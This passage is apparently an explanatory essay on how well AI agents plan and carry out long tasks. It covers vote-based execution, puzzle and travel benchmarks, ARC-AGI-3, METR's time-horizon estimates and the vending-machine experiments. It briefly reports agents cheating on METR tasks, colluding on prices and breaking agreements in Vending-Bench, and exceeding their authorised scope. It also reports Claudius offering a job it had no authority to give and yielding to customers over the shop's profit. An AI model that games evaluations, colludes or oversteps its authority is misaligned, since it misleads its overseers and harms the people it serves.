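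Separate calls also make it possible to vote on each move. MAKER keeps asking for the same move until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability $p$, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. MAKER also throws away badly formatted answers, because a formatting error may mean the reasoning went wrong too. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small, non-reasoning models were good enough.

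The calculation assumes that the calls make independent errors. Voting can't correct a mistake that most calls share, just as KataGo's search couldn't correct a misjudgement that affected all its lines of play. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting. MAKER's result also covers only execution, because its designers had already decided how to divide the task into steps. Dividing up an unfamiliar task is a large part of planning it.

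### Puzzles that require a search

Models can rely less on memory to solve a sliding-tile puzzle. In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 frame until they are in order. Researchers tested four language models on it without letting them use code or other tools. Feedback on their mistakes helped some of the models, but many of the solutions were long and roundabout.

The researchers then had an outside program supply only legal moves, and none of the models solved a single puzzle. The models went round in loops or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal, so they failed to choose a plan as well as to keep track of the board.

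*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on Sokoban puzzles simplified so that length would be the main difficulty. Performance fell consistently when solutions took more than 25 moves. The researchers then gave the models tools for the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard way to describe planning problems to a computer. These tools included a solver, which can find the moves by itself.

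The solver helped only modestly, which suggests that finding the moves wasn't the main difficulty. A model still has to describe the puzzle correctly to the solver, and Monti and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble counting characters and keeping track of positions. For this reason, a long, simple corridor can be difficult for a model even though a person would see the route at once. The Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues trained solved nearly all new levels, but it didn't have to read the board from text.

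Such results can go out of date within one generation of models. In a 2024 study cited by Shojaee and colleagues, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on PlanBench, a collection of standard planning problems.

### Budgets and hidden rules

An agent making a practical plan often has to find out its options first, and a choice that looks good alone may make the whole plan fail. Suppose a traveller has \$220 for two nights. In the first town, a good hotel costs \$120 and a plain one \$90. In the second town, the only hotel costs \$130. The traveller can afford the good hotel on the first night, but would then have only \$100 left for the second. An agent planning this trip has to check hotel prices in both towns before it books anything.

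*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use tools to plan trips of several days or shop for several products. The agents have to search for information, meet detailed requirements and stay within overall limits on time and money. Even frontier models struggled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents need to reason explicitly and reliably, and that using several tools in parallel gives a better balance between results and resources used.

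In *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, agents use tools to explore three environments and have to discover their hidden rules. A standard run takes more than 60 tool calls, and the longest runs average more than 400. People scored much higher than agents that used leading models, and simply scaling up didn't close the gap. The researchers sorted the agents' mistakes into eight types and traced them to a lack of basic abilities and to "in-context locking", which roughly means that an agent gets stuck in what its context already contains. This resembles self-conditioning, but an early guess about the rules, rather than a wrong sum, could hold the agent back.

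*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on language-model agents from 2023 to 2026. It found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer, that agents often succeed at the parts of a task but fail at the whole, and that adding tools and supporting programs doesn't consistently make a model more reliable. The first two patterns would appear even if the agents chose every plan correctly, because the accuracies of the individual steps multiply.

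### Unfamiliar games

The fastest recent progress came on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar interactive games, so an agent can't rely on a known procedure as it can in the Tower of Hanoi. People can solve all of the games. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

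Agents in UltraHorizon also have to discover how an environment works, so this progress is a good reason not to treat UltraHorizon's results as a limit on current models. But the tests differ, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't show that a model can plan a trip within a budget. Developers had also known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for six months before Astra's result and could have trained their models on similar games.

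The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to a test. The harness tells the model what happens in the game, sends the model's actions back and determines how much of the past the model can see. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation also reports a score of 99.9% on a second harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Context management means deciding what to keep in the text the model reads, for example by replacing a long record with a summary. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

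The same model gained 37 points on the same day, so the standard score partly measures how well the model copes with a long record of its own actions. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by deleting earlier turns, and MAKER gave each model call only the information needed for one move. An agent's ability to plan therefore depends on the whole system, not only the model. A model may choose a good next move when given a clear summary of what it has learned, but fail to extract that summary from hundreds of earlier moves.

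It is unclear from the scores whether the context management only helps the model remember or also stores the plan. A summary might record a fact about the game, such as that a key opens the blue door, or part of a plan, such as that the next step is to fetch the key. In the second case, the plan would be in the text that the system passes from one step to the next. Researchers could apply the causal test for planning by changing the planned step in a summary and leaving the facts as they are.

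## Records of AI agents on long tasks

A tester can partly separate planning from execution in a puzzle by giving the agent a finished plan. This is rarely possible for work that lasts hours or months. An agent repairing a large program has to decide what to try, remember what it has already tried, type the right commands and notice when one fails, and the record mostly shows the combined result.

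### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known records come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

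$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent should succeed at 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours. A smaller $\beta$ would make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter.

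METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

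| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so it is safer to describe Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and the plausible range for this model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. When a model solves many of the hardest tasks, few tasks remain that can set an upper limit on its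 horizon.

Cheating can distort the figures even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

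Records from inside companies also show shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

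Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 12 times the OpenAI figure. Much of that difference could come from how the tasks are timed. METR times professionals who are new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than Mythos Preview. Using a forecast for newer models instead, Naam puts the gap at 33 times, which familiarity with the tasks wouldn't explain on its own. The 16-minute figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

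### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. Each agent has a constant chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps and a mistake at any of them ended the attempt, as in the arithmetic of step accuracy. The chance of success is then

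$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is a half-life, so an agent with a horizon of 4 hours should succeed at half of 4-hour tasks, a quarter of 8-hour tasks and an eighth of 12-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be $h\log_2 1.25$, or about $0.32h$.

For Mythos Preview, that would be an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours instead of the published 3.1. If its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the true ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most about 0.19. Mythos Preview's figures alone are too uncertain to refute the idea, because the plausible range for its 80% horizon reaches 6.7 hours. But the ratio is below 0.32 for all six models in the table.

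Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, $k$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is smaller, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model and usually near 0.6, which gives a ratio of about 0.15. The value of $k$ changed little as models improved. For people, it was about 0.37.

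The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon. On tasks ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1% of the time. An agent with $k$ at 0.6 would succeed 6% of the time, and a person with the same 50% horizon about 20%. On very short tasks the order reverses, so the person would fail most often.

### Why the failure rate seems to fall

METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and don't follow the risk of failure through a single run. An agent might become less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it becomes familiar with the program it is repairing, but a falling rate in these data would not be enough to show that.

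A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of the tasks and 2 hours on the other half. Its failure rate on each task is constant, but its overall 50% horizon is about 8.3 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.4 hours, a ratio of 0.17. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths. At greater lengths, the agent has already failed nearly all the hard ones, so its success rate falls more slowly.

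METR has evidence of such a mix. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time alone determined the risk of failure, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on most of these tasks. The kind of task therefore seems to matter a great deal, as well as its length.

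The way METR converts human time into difficulty may also contribute to the gap between the two horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. A single logistic curve fitted to all the tasks may therefore be too flat for the long ones and exaggerate the gap. Random errors in the human times would also flatten the curve, as would failures on very short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

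These uncertainties become severe when an agent must succeed almost every time. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. Both curves fit the available data about equally well.

### A simulated year in business

Long tasks don't necessarily involve difficult trade-offs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that few of its tasks require efficient use of a limited resource and very few penalize mistakes. An agent running a business has to use limited resources efficiently, is penalized for its mistakes, and has to spend money long before it earns any.

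Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a vending machine to manage. In the second version, the agent starts with \$500 and pays a daily fee of \$2, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. An agent that avoided risk by doing nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt before the end of the year.

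The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock and set prices, while demand changes with the season and the weather. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, and the agent can't take back a payment. A large order may be cheaper per can but leave too little cash for the next problem. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than the agent can read at once, so it has to keep notes. According to Epoch AI, the score is the average over five runs.

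Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the latest test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182. The agents could email one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

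That could have been a plan to let the others keep their prices high while it took their customers, or a reaction to a few slow days with no thought of the earlier agreement. The year-end balance would look the same either way. The balance also depends on the competitors, so it isn't a clean measure of progress over models that ran a machine alone.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the shelves.

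The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after Claudius bought many metal cubes and, without checking their cost, priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered \$100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost \$15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from \$2.50 to \$2.95. It sold Coke Zero for \$3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

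Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, it announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could state a sensible policy, but it may have lost track of it later, or it may have given more weight to the friendly customer it was talking to than to the shop's profit. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests.

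Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had changed much besides the model. Claudius, the agent running the shop, could now always see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Its customers had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

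One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The rule made Claudius consider expenses and delays that it had often left out of its decisions.

A second agent, named Seymour Cash, was added as a manager to set targets and approve financial decisions, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. Both agents used the same model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

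The new models still made serious mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at \$10 an hour. The wage was below the legal minimum, and Claudius did not have the authority to make the offer.

In 2026, AI laboratories also reported agents that exceeded their authorised scope to pursue a task. This suggests that the agents sometimes gave the limits too little weight relative to the goal, or that they failed to recognise the limits.

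### Classifying what went wrong

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more systematically where long runs fail. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions needed to complete it, so repeating a failed action didn't make the task longer.

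They then lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. As tasks grew longer, success usually stayed steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in website tasks and later in operating system and database tasks.

METR's data seem to show the opposite pattern, with each additional hour adding less risk than the one before. The two results don't strictly conflict, because METR compares different tasks, while Wang and colleagues extended similar ones. Their agents may have reached a limit on how much they could keep track of. Some of the longer tasks were also bundles of independent tasks, which METR wouldn't count as long.

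The team attributed the failures to seven kinds of cause: the environment, the instructions, planning, false assumptions, forgetting a constraint, limited memory and the build-up of earlier errors. Deleting a database backup before the new copy is complete, for example, might be a planning error. An agent might also propose a change to the payment tables after being told never to touch them. This counts as forgetting a constraint if the instruction is still in the agent's context, and as limited memory if it has dropped out.

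Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and a language model labelled the rest after the team had compared it with one human rater on 40 runs. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If chance agreement is 20%, raters who agree 69% of the time have a kappa of 0.61. That was the value for the two experts. The language model and the human rater reached 0.84.

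Oddly, the model's labels matched a person's more closely than two experts' labels matched each other. The model may have learned one rater's way of applying the categories, or the difference may be chance, since 40 runs is a small sample. Either way, a kappa of 0.61 between experts means the cause of a failure is often open to dispute.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their main chart doesn't establish this, because it groups failures by task type, not task length. The group that includes planning accounts for 72.5% of failures, but it also covers problems with the environment, misread instructions and accumulated errors.

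### Planning or quick correction

A label in a log is also an untested judgement about a cause. When Claudius sold cubes below cost, it might have planned badly, forgotten what it had paid, lacked an easy way to look it up, or valued pleasing the customer over making a profit. Making the cost permanently visible would have tested the second and third explanations if Anthropic had changed nothing else. Marcus raises a similar problem with METR's curve in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that much of the recent improvement probably comes from the tools around the models.

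Success is just as hard to interpret. One agent may work out why a program crashes and make a single correct repair. Another may try 40 changes, run the tests after each and keep whatever helps. If both finish, they get the same score, although the second never planned more than one step ahead. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Both would help an agent that doesn't plan far ahead, especially on tasks where a wrong attempt rarely does harm.

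A tester could distinguish the two agents by allowing only three test runs, or by making each change permanent. The success rate of the agent that depends on trial and error should then fall far more than the other's. To find out why a run failed, the tester could restart it shortly before the mistake and change one thing at a time, such as correcting a note or supplying an expert's plan. If the agent succeeds with its original plan and the corrected note, the plan was good enough and the memory had failed.
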